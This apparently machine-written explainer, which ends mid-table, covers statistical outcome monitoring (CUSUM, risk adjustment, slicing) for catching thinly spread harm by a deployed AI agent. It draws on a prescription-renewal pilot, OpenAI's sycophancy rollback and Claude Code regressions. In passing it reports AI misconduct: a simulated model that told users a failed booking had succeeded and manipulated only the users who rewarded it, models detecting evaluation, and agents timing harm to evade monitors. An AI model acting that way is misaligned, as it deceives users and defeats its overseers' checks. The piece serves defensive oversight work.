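# Detecting quiet harm by a deployed AI agent from outcome statistics

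## What outcome monitoring is and why an AI agent might need it

Outcome monitoring means tracking what happens to the people or tasks that someone handles and checking whether bad results occur more often than they should. Hospitals use it to monitor surgeons and whole departments. It could also be used on an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on its own, if the agent handles enough cases for its rate of bad results to be informative. Outcome monitoring covers only results, while other kinds of monitoring examine the agent's actions and written reasoning.

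Outcome monitoring suits harm that is spread thinly over many cases, each with an innocent explanation. For example, an elderly woman on blood-pressure tablets might faint and go to hospital. Because this sometimes happens to elderly people on these tablets, a reviewer who opens her file finds a defensible prescription followed by an ordinary misfortune. The reviewer finds the same in the next file, and can't prove harm from any single record. This is partly how Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, went unnoticed for years.

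### An invented prescription agent

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a day. When it performs normally, 1% of its patients, or about 10 of each day's patients, have an unplanned hospital visit within 30 days of the renewal, mostly for reasons unrelated to the drug. Then something changes, perhaps because of a faulty model update, and the share rises to 1.2%. About two more of each day's patients now end up in hospital, or about 730 more a year, and nobody can identify which patients were harmed by the change.

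The hospital visit is the *adverse outcome*, the bad event that the monitor counts. A *unit* is whatever the monitor tracks as one thing, such as a doctor, a hospital, a model version or a single deployment. The 1% is the *expected rate*, the share of cases in which the adverse outcome would occur if the unit were performing normally. The extra 730 visits are *excess harms*, adverse outcomes beyond the number expected. Either a faulty update or a deliberate policy of harm could produce them. Deliberate harm is harder to detect because an *adversarial agent*, one that tries to cause harm without setting off the alarm, can choose when to cause it.

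### What tests and action checks can miss

Developers normally look for problems before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 survey of post-release monitoring published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, describes pre-release evaluation as valuable but limited. Most of it takes place in controlled settings, a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Simulated patients also never go to hospital, so testing the prescription agent on them can't show whether it causes more hospital visits. Even a trial on 1,000 real patients would compare about 10 visits with about 12, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

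Another approach is to check the agent's actions as it takes them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends sending tool calls, credential requests and outgoing messages through an independent checkpoint that the agent cannot disable, so that a clearly prohibited action never takes effect. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, says the strength of real-time failure detection should depend on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and how much the agent is able to do. *CENTRY* (2026) describes statistical monitors that raise an alarm when a stream of per-step safety signals shows risk above a threshold.

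The large advantage of these checks over outcome monitoring is that they can stop the harm, but they depend on the bad step looking bad. A rule can forbid the renewal of an opioid. It is much harder to write a rule against renewing prescriptions slightly too readily, when a reasonable doctor might have signed each one. Outcome monitoring works without a theory of what the agent is doing wrong, but it is slower, because people have to come to harm before there is anything to count.

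### Where the charts came from

The statistics used in outcome monitoring began in arms production. In 1943 Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, devised the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) for the American war effort. Inspecting ammunition often means firing it, so testing a fixed sample of several hundred rounds wastes ammunition when the first fifty already show whether the batch is good or bad. Wald's test adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to a running total after each item, and inspection stops when the total crosses one of two limits.

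A test of that kind suits a batch that is either good or bad from the start, but a production line may run well for months and then get worse. To detect such changes, the British statistician E. S. Page published the *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM chart, in 1954. It keeps the same running total but resets it to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold.

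In medicine, an early answer matters because each further observation is another patient. Health services also acquired a formal duty to monitor and improve the quality of their care, known as *clinical governance*, a term Britain's National Health Service adopted in the late 1990s. An annual report can meet part of that duty, but it may come many months after a surgeon's results began to worsen. A sequential chart is updated as each case's result arrives.

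Control charts had to change when they moved from factories to hospitals, and the statistician William Woodall reviewed those changes in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* (2006). Factories often sample a portion of their output, while health-care charts tend to include every case. Patients also differ widely, whereas factory conditions are well controlled. *Risk adjustment* accounts for a unit's *case mix*, which is how risky its cases were before the unit handled them, by giving each case its own expected probability of a bad outcome. This keeps a surgeon from looking bad for accepting the frailest patients. Woodall adds that in public health nobody can quickly return the process to normal after an alarm. An AI agent's cases vary as a hospital's do, but it is closer to a factory in this respect because its operator can switch it off or restore last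 month's version in an afternoon.

### Chance, evidence and alarms

A normal agent averages ten visits a day, but the daily count varies by chance. With 1,000 patients and a 1% risk for each, the standard deviation of that count is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3.1, so many days will have 7 visits and many will have 13. One day's count therefore can't reliably distinguish a normal agent from a harmful one that averages 12. Over longer periods, the gap between the two agents' total visits grows in proportion to the number of cases, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

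A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of the observed outcome if the unit is harmful by its probability if the unit is normal. Suppose the hospitalisation rate is 1% for a normal unit and 1.2% for a harmful one. A patient who goes to hospital then gives a ratio of 1.2% to 1%, or 1.2. A patient who stays well gives a ratio of 98.8% to 99%, or about 0.998, which is very slight evidence in the agent's favour. If the cases are independent, multiplying their ratios gives the likelihood ratio for all of them together.

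| Period | Expected visits, normal agent | Expected visits, harmful agent | Standard deviation, normal agent | Likelihood ratio if the count equals the harmful agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 12 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 days | 100 | 120 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| 30 days | 300 | 360 | 17.2 | about 300 |

So a day with 12 visits is almost no evidence of harm, but a month with 360 is strong evidence. The odds that the agent is harmful also depend on how plausible harm was beforehand, so a ratio of 300 does not make them 300 to 1. The ratio is also only valid if 1% was the right rate to expect. If sicker patients had started using the service, there could be 360 visits even with a good agent.

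Someone has to decide when to act on such figures. Running an ordinary significance test every evening at the usual 5% level would produce frequent *false alarms*, which are alarms for a unit that is performing normally, because the 5% chance applies to each day's test separately. For this agent, the test would raise an alarm at 16 visits or more, since a normal agent has less than a 5% chance of so high a count. A normal agent reaches 16 on about one day in 21, so the operator should expect about 17 false alarms a year. The chance of getting through 90 days without one is about 1%.

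Testing the total to date, instead of each day's count, delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them. With enough tests, chance alone will push the total past any fixed number of standard deviations. Woodall likewise notes that a sequential test that users restart repeatedly will eventually raise a false alarm with probability one. Any lasting rise in the true rate will also set off an alarm eventually, so what matters is the time until a false alarm and the time until a real one.

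For that reason he urges designers to judge a chart by measures such as its *average run length*, here the average number of cases until an alarm. A good chart has a long average run length for a normal unit and a short one for a harmful unit. The nightly test averages about 21,000 cases until an alarm for the normal agent and 6,500 for the harmful one. This is poor, because an alarm in the first week could easily have come from either agent.

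*Detection delay* is the number of cases, or the time, between the start of harm and the alarm. For the prescription agent, it is at least as long as the wait for results. If the harm begins on 1 March, the 30-day record for that day's patients is complete on 31 March. The nightly test needs six or seven days' worth of cases on average, so the alarm comes about five weeks after the harm begins. By then the agent has caused roughly 70 excess visits, including some that haven't happened yet. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the alarm further, leading to more excess visits.

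Monitoring many units at once creates two more problems. First, normal hospitals usually differ from each other more than chance alone would produce, generally because of unmeasured differences in case mix. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*, and Woodall warns that it can considerably increase the number of false alarms. Second, if the nightly test were run on a hundred normal agents, about five would set off an alarm every evening, making a real alarm hard to pick out. The share of all alarms that are false is called the *false discovery rate*.

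### Where AI monitoring stands

Little of this has reached AI. The NIST survey draws on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a review that grew from 23 papers to 87. (The survey reports over 250 participants in total, but the attendances it lists add up to 216.) Rao and colleagues identified six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. The others cover human factors, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on human flourishing. Overall, they found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent".

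A count of patients who went to hospital does not fit neatly into any of the six, though it overlaps with both functionality and large-scale impact. An outcome chart would have to fill several of the gaps in the survey. Workshop participants asked how to establish a baseline for performance, and how far a system may depart from it before someone acts. A question raised in one of the reviewed papers is how incident reports could ever capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". Another paper suggests that useful monitoring methods may already exist in research with a different framing. Research on hospital statistics is a plausible place to look for them.

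Researchers and companies have begun to apply at least the mathematics of outcome monitoring to AI. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews the use of CUSUM and other control charts to detect decline in medical AI; one study it covers charted data shifts in two sets of COVID-19 audio recordings. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points to methods that track a deployed model's risk even when the true answers arrive late, as they would for the prescription agent. AgentSPC, a commercial product, offers control charts of an agent's accuracy on a set of test questions, its response length and its speed. All of these monitor the model or its data. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) is closer to outcome monitoring. It proposes pooling reports from individuals and running sequential tests on them to find groups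 that a system harms disproportionately, but it depends on people suspecting that something went wrong and reporting it.

Agents have had less attention. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applied sequential monitors to recorded runs of tool-using agents. Over runs of only four episodes, the unmonitored agents averaged two violations each, and the paper concludes that statistical monitoring is not enough on its own over such short horizons. No organisation appears to have published a clinical-style outcome chart for a deployed AI agent. Medicine has long used such charts, but using them for AI agents is still a proposal with no track record.

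The nearest real counterpart to the invented agent is in Utah, where Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions since January 2026 under a special arrangement with the state. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, then 5–10% of renewals each month. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, requires monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the AI, and requires the company to report any adverse health outcome it "becomes aware" of that resulted from a renewal. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since begun an independent review.

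Measuring agreement is sensible because it would expose a careless agent. It would be much less useful for detecting quiet harm, where by assumption a physician reading the file would have signed too. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also lists safety outcomes among the things the pilot tracks, but it says that nobody can yet describe the safety of such renewals with confidence, partly because patients choose whether to use the service.

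The numbers are also small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, and the company's statement that there were no adverse events. At the invented agent's rate of 1%, about six hospital visits would follow 600 renewals for reasons unrelated to the renewals, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 1 in 400. Doctronic's background rate may well be lower, since its list leaves out many riskier drugs. Still, the company probably counted no adverse events because the term covers only harms that someone has traced to a renewal and reported. An outcome chart would count every visit, traced or not, but it would need about fifty times as many cases to show a rise from 1% to 1.2% as clearly as it does in the invented agent's first month.

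## Choosing the outcome to count and the unit to watch

Before seeing any results, the designer of an outcome chart has to decide which bad event to count and which cases to count together. Anyone who searches a year of data for the worst-looking outcome in the worst-looking group of patients will find something alarming, even if the agent is causing no harm.

In *Measuring Performance*, the National Quality Forum, an American organisation that endorses measures of medical quality, lists importance, scientific acceptability, feasibility and usability as general criteria for choosing which outcome to count. Detecting quiet harm by an agent requires four narrower tests: someone other than the agent should record the outcome, and the outcome should matter in itself, happen often enough to count, and become known quickly.

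### What makes an outcome worth counting

The record of outcomes should come from someone other than the party being measured. The US government publishes each nursing home's rate of serious falls, using assessments that the homes fill in themselves. In September 2025 the inspector general of the US health department compared those assessments with hospital claims (*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*). The homes had left out 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay among residents enrolled in Medicare, the federal insurance programme. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported these falls, so a family that chose a home for its low rate may have picked one that under-reported falls. An AI agent that writes its own follow-up notes could likewise produce a misleadingly low rate of harm, even without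 intending to deceive.

The list of cases needs the same protection as the list of bad events. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in only 72% of cases in the first five months of the Utah pilot. A chart limited to completed renewals would improve whenever the agent turned away sicker patients. It would also miss a woman who had a stroke after the agent wrongly refused her blood-pressure tablets. It's safer to include every patient who makes a request, whatever the agent does.

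An outcome matters in itself if it is bad for the patient, not just a sign that something bad may follow. An unplanned hospital visit mostly qualifies. *Is the Readmission Rate a Valid Quality Indicator?*, a review of research on patients who return to hospital after discharge, notes that care after discharge affects readmission figures, and that the figures often mix planned with unplanned returns. The prescription agent's chart should therefore leave out planned visits, such as a scheduled hip replacement.

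Counting hospital visits alone has a worse flaw. A patient who dies at home never reaches the hospital, so an update that killed some patients could lower the count. *Evaluation of hospital outcomes* notes that a hospital's high mortality could in theory produce a low readmission rate. In *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*, about a fifth of the hospitals that looked average on readmissions moved into the high or low group once the researchers counted deaths as well. For the prescription agent, the solution is to count any patient who has an unplanned hospital visit or dies within 30 days.

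Whether an outcome is common enough to be useful depends more on the expected number of events than on the number of cases. The rise from 300 to 360 hospital visits in a month of the prescription agent's cases is about 3.5 standard deviations. If one patient in 2,000 dies within 30 days, it would take 600 days' worth of patients to reach 300 expected deaths, the number at which a rise of one fifth would stand out as clearly.

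Deaths are still worth charting separately, because some harm is mostly fatal. If an update caused one extra death a day, a month's deaths would rise from 15 to 45, an increase of nearly eight standard deviations. The same 30 deaths would raise the combined count of visits and deaths by only 1.7 standard deviations. A designer also can't assume that different outcomes move together. *The association between outcome-based quality indicators for intensive care units* found no significant association between units' results on mortality, readmission and length of stay.

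The 30-day window is a compromise. A 90-day window would catch slower harms, but it would also count about three times as many unrelated visits. If the agent still caused only two extra visits per 1,000 patients, the monitor would need three times as many cases to show the rise as clearly. Each result would also arrive two months later, and more patients would be exposed in the meantime.

The table compares five candidate outcomes.

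| Outcome | Does someone else record it? | Does it matter in itself? | Is it common enough? | Is it known quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Yes, in official registers | Yes | Usually not, unless the harm is mostly fatal | Fairly quickly |
| Unplanned hospital visit | Yes, the hospital or insurer | Mostly, though some visits are good care | Yes, about 10 a day | After 30 days, plus any delay in the records |
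| Reversal on appeal | Yes, the appeal body | Mostly | Only if many people appeal | Often not for months |
| Complaint | Only if the agent doesn't handle complaints | Partly | It varies | Within days, if the person notices |
| User rating | Yes, but the agent can influence it | No | Yes | At once |

Reversals on appeal would suit an agent that decides insurance claims or benefits, because an independent person re-examines the decision. But they reveal only wrongful refusals, since nobody appeals against a renewal they asked for. An agent that renewed too readily would look good on this measure. Complaints depend on someone suspecting the agent, and a newspaper story could double them overnight even if the agent hadn't changed.

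### How user ratings misled OpenAI

Ratings are the most convenient of the five because they arrive immediately and cost almost nothing, but harmful behaviour can raise them. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

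OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring ones. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing it with the old one. The new version did well in the test, which OpenAI also judged partly by these ratings.

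None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in the test liked it. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that this version won because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against it. OpenAI could see something was wrong by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

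Ratings used to train a model can't also be relied on to reveal its harm, because once training has pushed the model towards thumbs-ups, more thumbs-ups could mean better help or better flattery. OpenAI didn't measure how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, but a simulation isolates the effect of training on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. Other language models played the users, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens with real users.

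Patients who ask for a renewal usually want it approved, so a prescription agent that renewed too readily would probably please them. The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists benchmarks that include the AI's approval rate, the time to renewal and a customer-satisfaction score. All three could improve as such an agent got worse, though the agreement also tracks whether physicians concur.

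Doctronic's proposal, attached to the agreement, also describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. This is a natural way to improve a product, but it would be risky if the operator used the same outcomes to monitor for harm. An agent trained to reduce hospital visits could learn to discourage sick patients from going. The operator should keep at least one important outcome out of training.

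Ratings and complaints are still useful. OpenAI was watching user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend when it recognised the problem. Someone should read what users write, because it may describe a harm nobody thought to count.

### What counts as one agent

The unit to watch is less obvious for an AI agent than for a surgeon, because an agent is a combination of a model version, a system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gives it), settings and tools, and the operator can change any of these overnight. The same model may also serve many customers and do several types of task. The best unit depends on what could cause the harm. A bad model update affects everyone who uses that version, while a badly written prompt may affect only the clinic that wrote it. A regulator may care more about the company. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Doctronic,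 Legion, Nolla and August among the companies now in Utah's pilots.

Pooling all the cases gives the most data, but it can hide harm confined to one group, or *slice*. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, even when only 2% of users would reward manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and behaved normally with nearly everyone else.

Two invented faults in the prescription agent show the trade-off. One is the rise from 1% to 1.2% across all patients. The other raises the risk from 1% to 3%, but only for the 20 patients a day who take a blood thinner.

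| Fault | Cases on the chart | Expected visits in 30 days, normal agent | Expected visits in 30 days, faulty agent | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, 1% to 1.2% | All patients | 300 | 360 | 3.5 |
| All patients, 1% to 1.2% | Blood-thinner patients only | 6 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Blood-thinner patients only, 1% to 3% | All patients | 300 | 312 | 0.7 |
| Blood-thinner patients only, 1% to 3% | Blood-thinner patients only | 6 | 18 | 4.9 |

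On the pooled chart, 12 extra visits look like ordinary variation. They stand out on the blood-thinner chart, where a normal agent would produce 18 or more visits in fewer than one month in 10,000. But an operator with only small charts like that one would miss the general fault, because a slice of 20 patients a day needs 1,500 days, about four years, to reach the 300 expected visits that the pooled chart reaches in a month.

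Splitting the data more finely soon leaves too few patients in each group. The Utah programme covers 191 drugs. If the invented agent's patients were spread evenly over that many, each drug would have about five patients a day and one expected hospital visit every 19 days. If each drug's patients were divided again by clinic and model version, most charts would have too little data to show anything for months.

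A reasonable compromise is to keep one chart for the whole deployment and one for each of a few subgroups, chosen in advance because harm seems most likely to concentrate there or would be most serious. Adding more charts also produces more false alarms. The intensive-care study recommends something similar for hospitals, which would report separate figures for low-risk and high-risk patients as well as overall figures.

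If the operator updates the model every week and starts a new chart for each version, no chart will reach the month of cases needed to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%, and a fault that persists through ten versions could go undetected on all ten charts. The main chart should therefore continue through updates, with the date of each update marked on it. The operator should also store the model version, prompt, settings, clinic and drug with each case, so that investigators can later regroup the cases in ways nobody planned.

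### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2026, when users complained for weeks that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Began | Ended | Duration | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days | Users who kept the default, on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
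| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days | Sessions left idle for over an hour, on the same two models |
| Prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered it because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. The bug came from an attempt to make old sessions faster to resume. The software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed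 more.

From the outside, these faults looked like one vague and inconsistent decline. Two of them overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active for six days in mid-April. A programmer who left a session open over lunch might hit the bug every afternoon, while a colleague who worked in short bursts might never hit it. Averaging all users mixed people who had different problems with people who had none.

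Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests didn't help much. Before lowering the effort setting, the company had measured only a slight loss of intelligence, which it accepted in exchange for speed. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in idle sessions. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Once the company began looking for the cause, it needed more than a week to find and confirm it. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the prompt instruction, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

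Charts organised by model version would have been misleading, because all three faults affected people using Opus 4.6 even though the model itself never changed. Comparing products was more useful. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API had no such trouble, which suggested that the fault lay in the software around the model. Splitting sessions by idle time would have isolated the bug, but nobody had a reason to split them that way until they knew roughly what the bug was.

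A fault's duration also affects how easily it can be detected. If faults lasting 34, 15 and 4 days had each raised the risk for all of the prescription agent's patients from 1% to 1.2%, the excess visits would have come to about 3.7, 2.5 and 1.3 standard deviations. The 4-day fault would have been indistinguishable from chance, though it would have caused only about eight extra visits.

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three overlapping infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in different ways on different hardware. One of them affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

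The harm in both cases was accidental. In 2026, one change was a bug and the other two were trade-offs whose downsides Anthropic had underestimated. No one, human or model, was trying to hide anything, and it still took weeks to separate the causes. Anthropic also had the advantage that programmers can often see within minutes that code is bad and say so. The prescription agent's operator wouldn't have that advantage, because a patient who faints three weeks after a renewal has little reason to suspect the software.

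### A checklist for the prescription agent

- Count any unplanned hospital visit or death within 30 days of a request, and chart deaths separately as well.
- Take both from hospital, insurance and death records that the agent can't edit, and keep them out of its training.
- Include every request, whether the agent renews the prescription, refuses it or passes it to a doctor.
- Run one chart for the whole deployment, and don't restart it when the model or prompt changes.
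- Before launch, choose three or four slices to chart separately, such as patients on blood thinners and patients over 80.
- Store the model version, prompt, settings, clinic and drug with every case.
- Have someone read the complaints each week, but don't treat a high satisfaction score as evidence of safety.

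## Setting the expected rate: risk adjustment and random assignment

An outcome chart compares actual outcomes with expected ones, so a wrong expected rate can hide harm or set off alarms about a good agent. The prescription example used an assumed rate of 1%. A real operator would have to estimate the rate, either from the records of past patients or by sending some current patients to someone other than the agent.

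### Why raw rates mislead

Suppose two heart surgeons each operate on 500 patients. Nationally, 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die after this operation.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 400, of whom 6 died (1.5%) | 100, of whom 1 died (1%) |
| High-risk patients | 100, of whom 12 died (12%) | 400, of whom 36 died (9%) |
| All patients | 18 deaths (3.6%) | 37 deaths (7.4%) |
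| Deaths expected at national rates | 14 | 41 |
| Observed deaths divided by expected | 1.29 | 0.90 |

Surgeon B's death rate is twice Surgeon A's, but B had a lower death rate than A among both high-risk and low-risk patients. B's overall rate is higher only because four-fifths of B's patients were high-risk. Even the adjusted figures don't prove that A is the worse surgeon, since chance alone would often add four deaths to A's total.

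The same mistake could make an AI agent look better than it is. If a clinic gives the agent its simple renewals and its doctors the difficult ones, the agent's patients will probably have a lower rate of hospital visits, even if the agent handles them worse than a doctor would.

### Giving each patient an expected probability

Two risk groups are too crude for most purposes, because patients differ in age, illnesses and much else. The usual tool for risk adjustment is a *logistic model*, which combines several risk factors into one probability:

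p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here p is the patient's expected probability of a bad outcome, each x is a risk factor, and each b is a weight. A statistician fits the model to past cases by choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The sum in the inner brackets is the patient's score, and the formula turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 0.7 to the score roughly doubles the odds of a bad outcome.

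Suppose we fit a model to the renewals that doctors handled before the agent launched. The model starts every patient at −5.5 and adds 0.3 for each decade of age over 50, 0.7 for heart failure, and 1.2 for a hospital stay in the past year.

| Patient | Score | Expected probability of a hospital visit |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, neither condition | −5.5 | 0.4% |
| Aged 70, heart failure | −5.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 = −4.2 | 1.5% |
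| Aged 80, heart failure and a recent hospital stay | −5.5 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 1.2 = −2.7 | 6.3% |

The expected number of visits is the sum of the probabilities, about 0.08 for these three patients. For a month of the agent's cases, the operator adds up 30,000 such probabilities and compares the sum with the actual number of visits. If the service has just taken on several nursing homes, the sum might rise from 300 to 360, and 360 visits would then be normal.

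Case mix does shift like this in practice. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns studied 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London between 1992 and 1995 in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998). They predicted each patient's risk of death with the Parsonnet score, an American scale that adds up points for risk factors. The average predicted risk varied between 8.7% and 10.6% from year to year, mainly because the patients' ages changed.

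### How the expected rate goes wrong

The St George's study also shows that a risk model from another time or place can predict too many deaths. The Parsonnet score, derived in New Jersey in 1989, predicted 376 deaths, but 277 patients died. The death rate could have risen by a third and still looked better than expected.

Poloniecki and colleagues therefore rescaled the score to match the unit's own earlier results. In one run of 313 operations, 27 patients died. The original score predicted 26.4 deaths, so it would have given no sign of trouble. The rescaled score predicted 16, and the chart crossed its limit, which gave a reason to check. That run may still have been bad luck, because the unit's results soon recovered and its adjusted death rates didn't differ significantly between years.

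Regular retraining keeps a model current. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, tested this on a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. Their monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the calculator unchanged, but the calculator's predictions stayed accurate when they kept retraining it.

For an outcome chart, though, refitting can build the harm into the baseline. Suppose the operator refits the prescription model every month to the agent's cases from the past year. If a faulty update raises the rate to 1.2%, the expected rate will gradually rise to 1.2% over the next year. From then on, the agent will look normal on the chart. Similarly, a baseline drawn from Harold Shipman's earlier patients would have included people he had murdered. It's safer to fit the model to cases from before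 the launch, and to update it only with cases the agent didn't handle.

A third problem is risk factors that nobody recorded. Suppose 10% of the agent's patients are frail, with a 4% risk of a hospital visit, and everyone else has a risk of about 0.67%. The overall rate is then 1%. If the share of frail patients rises to 16%, the overall rate becomes 1.2%, and if the risk model omits frailty, this increase looks the same as one caused by the agent. Comparing a unit with its own past avoids this problem only while the missing factor stays constant. Differences in that factor between units contribute to overdispersion.

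Risk adjustment can also include too much. If the prescription model included the dose, and the agent began prescribing doses that were too high, the model would predict more hospital visits, and the extra visits would not show up as an excess over the expected rate. The model should use only facts that were fixed before the agent saw the request.

Diagnoses need the same care if the agent can add them to the record. At Lausanne University Hospital, staff recorded more diagnoses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on wards that used an AI sepsis programme, but not on comparison wards (*An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*). That may well reflect better detection, but a risk model that used the new diagnoses would have predicted more deaths on the AI wards, just as it would if surgeons exaggerated their patients' risks.

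### When predictions change the outcome

A risk model reflects what happened under the old way of working. Once people act on an AI's predictions, the predictions can change the outcomes being predicted, an effect researchers call *performativity*. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), the published version of the nausea-calculator paper, provided a basis for monitoring when this happens.

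Its main example is a hospital system that estimates each patient's chance of septic shock under ordinary care. Suppose the system flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would go into shock without extra treatment. If doctors give early antibiotics and prevent shock in 40 of those 50, only 10 of the flagged patients go into shock, so the system appears to have been right about 10 patients when it was right about 50.

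An obvious remedy is to check the predictions only against patients who didn't get the extra treatment. Feng and colleagues explain that this can mislead, because those patients tend to have low scores, and because the mix changes as doctors come to trust the system more. They prove that the method can still detect a change if the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds:

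- Doctors decide whom to treat using only the predicted risk and other recorded facts.
- Doctors also use unrecorded facts, but the resulting bias stays constant. If untreated patients with a predicted risk of 10% had always gone into shock 8% of the time, a rise to 12% would still reveal an increase of four percentage points.

The records alone can't confirm that doctors used only recorded facts. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which a monitor that ignored performativity was unreliable. The simulated tool predicted unplanned readmissions within 30 days, and doctors used it to decide who needed a follow-up appointment. That monitor was the fastest to detect some faults and among the slowest to detect others. Assigning follow-ups at random sped up detection of faults that affected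 patients who had a follow-up, but slowed detection of faults that affected patients who didn't, because it left fewer of those patients to observe.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, try to correct for the distortion by estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the septic shock example, they would add the 40 prevented cases to the 10 observed ones. In their simulations, when a tool raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the share of its alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. But the correction needs an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works, which again requires that treated and untreated patients have no hidden differences.

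Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a more direct test that assigns predictions at random before deployment and checks whether outcomes differ. They tried it in simulations and on existing datasets. With real patients it would often be unethical, because some would be treated based on random predictions.

These methods mostly check whether predictions are accurate, and an accurate system can still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when this happens. For instance, a tool might wrongly predict that certain patients will die whatever doctors do. If doctors then offer those patients only palliative care, the patients die and the prediction looks correct.

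The operator wants to measure how the prescription agent's decisions affect patients, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patients under a doctor. Good advice can also add to the count, as when the agent rightly sends a woman with chest pain to hospital.

### Finding something to compare the agent with

A hospital can compare one doctor with thousands of others, and a single bad doctor barely changes the average. An AI agent may have no peers to compare it with. If the same model renews every prescription in a state, a fault in it affects every clinic at once, so comparing clinics would not reveal it. The operator needs another basis for comparison.

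| Comparator | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's earlier version | Cheap, with plenty of past cases | Patients and hospitals may have changed since, and the old version may have had the same fault |
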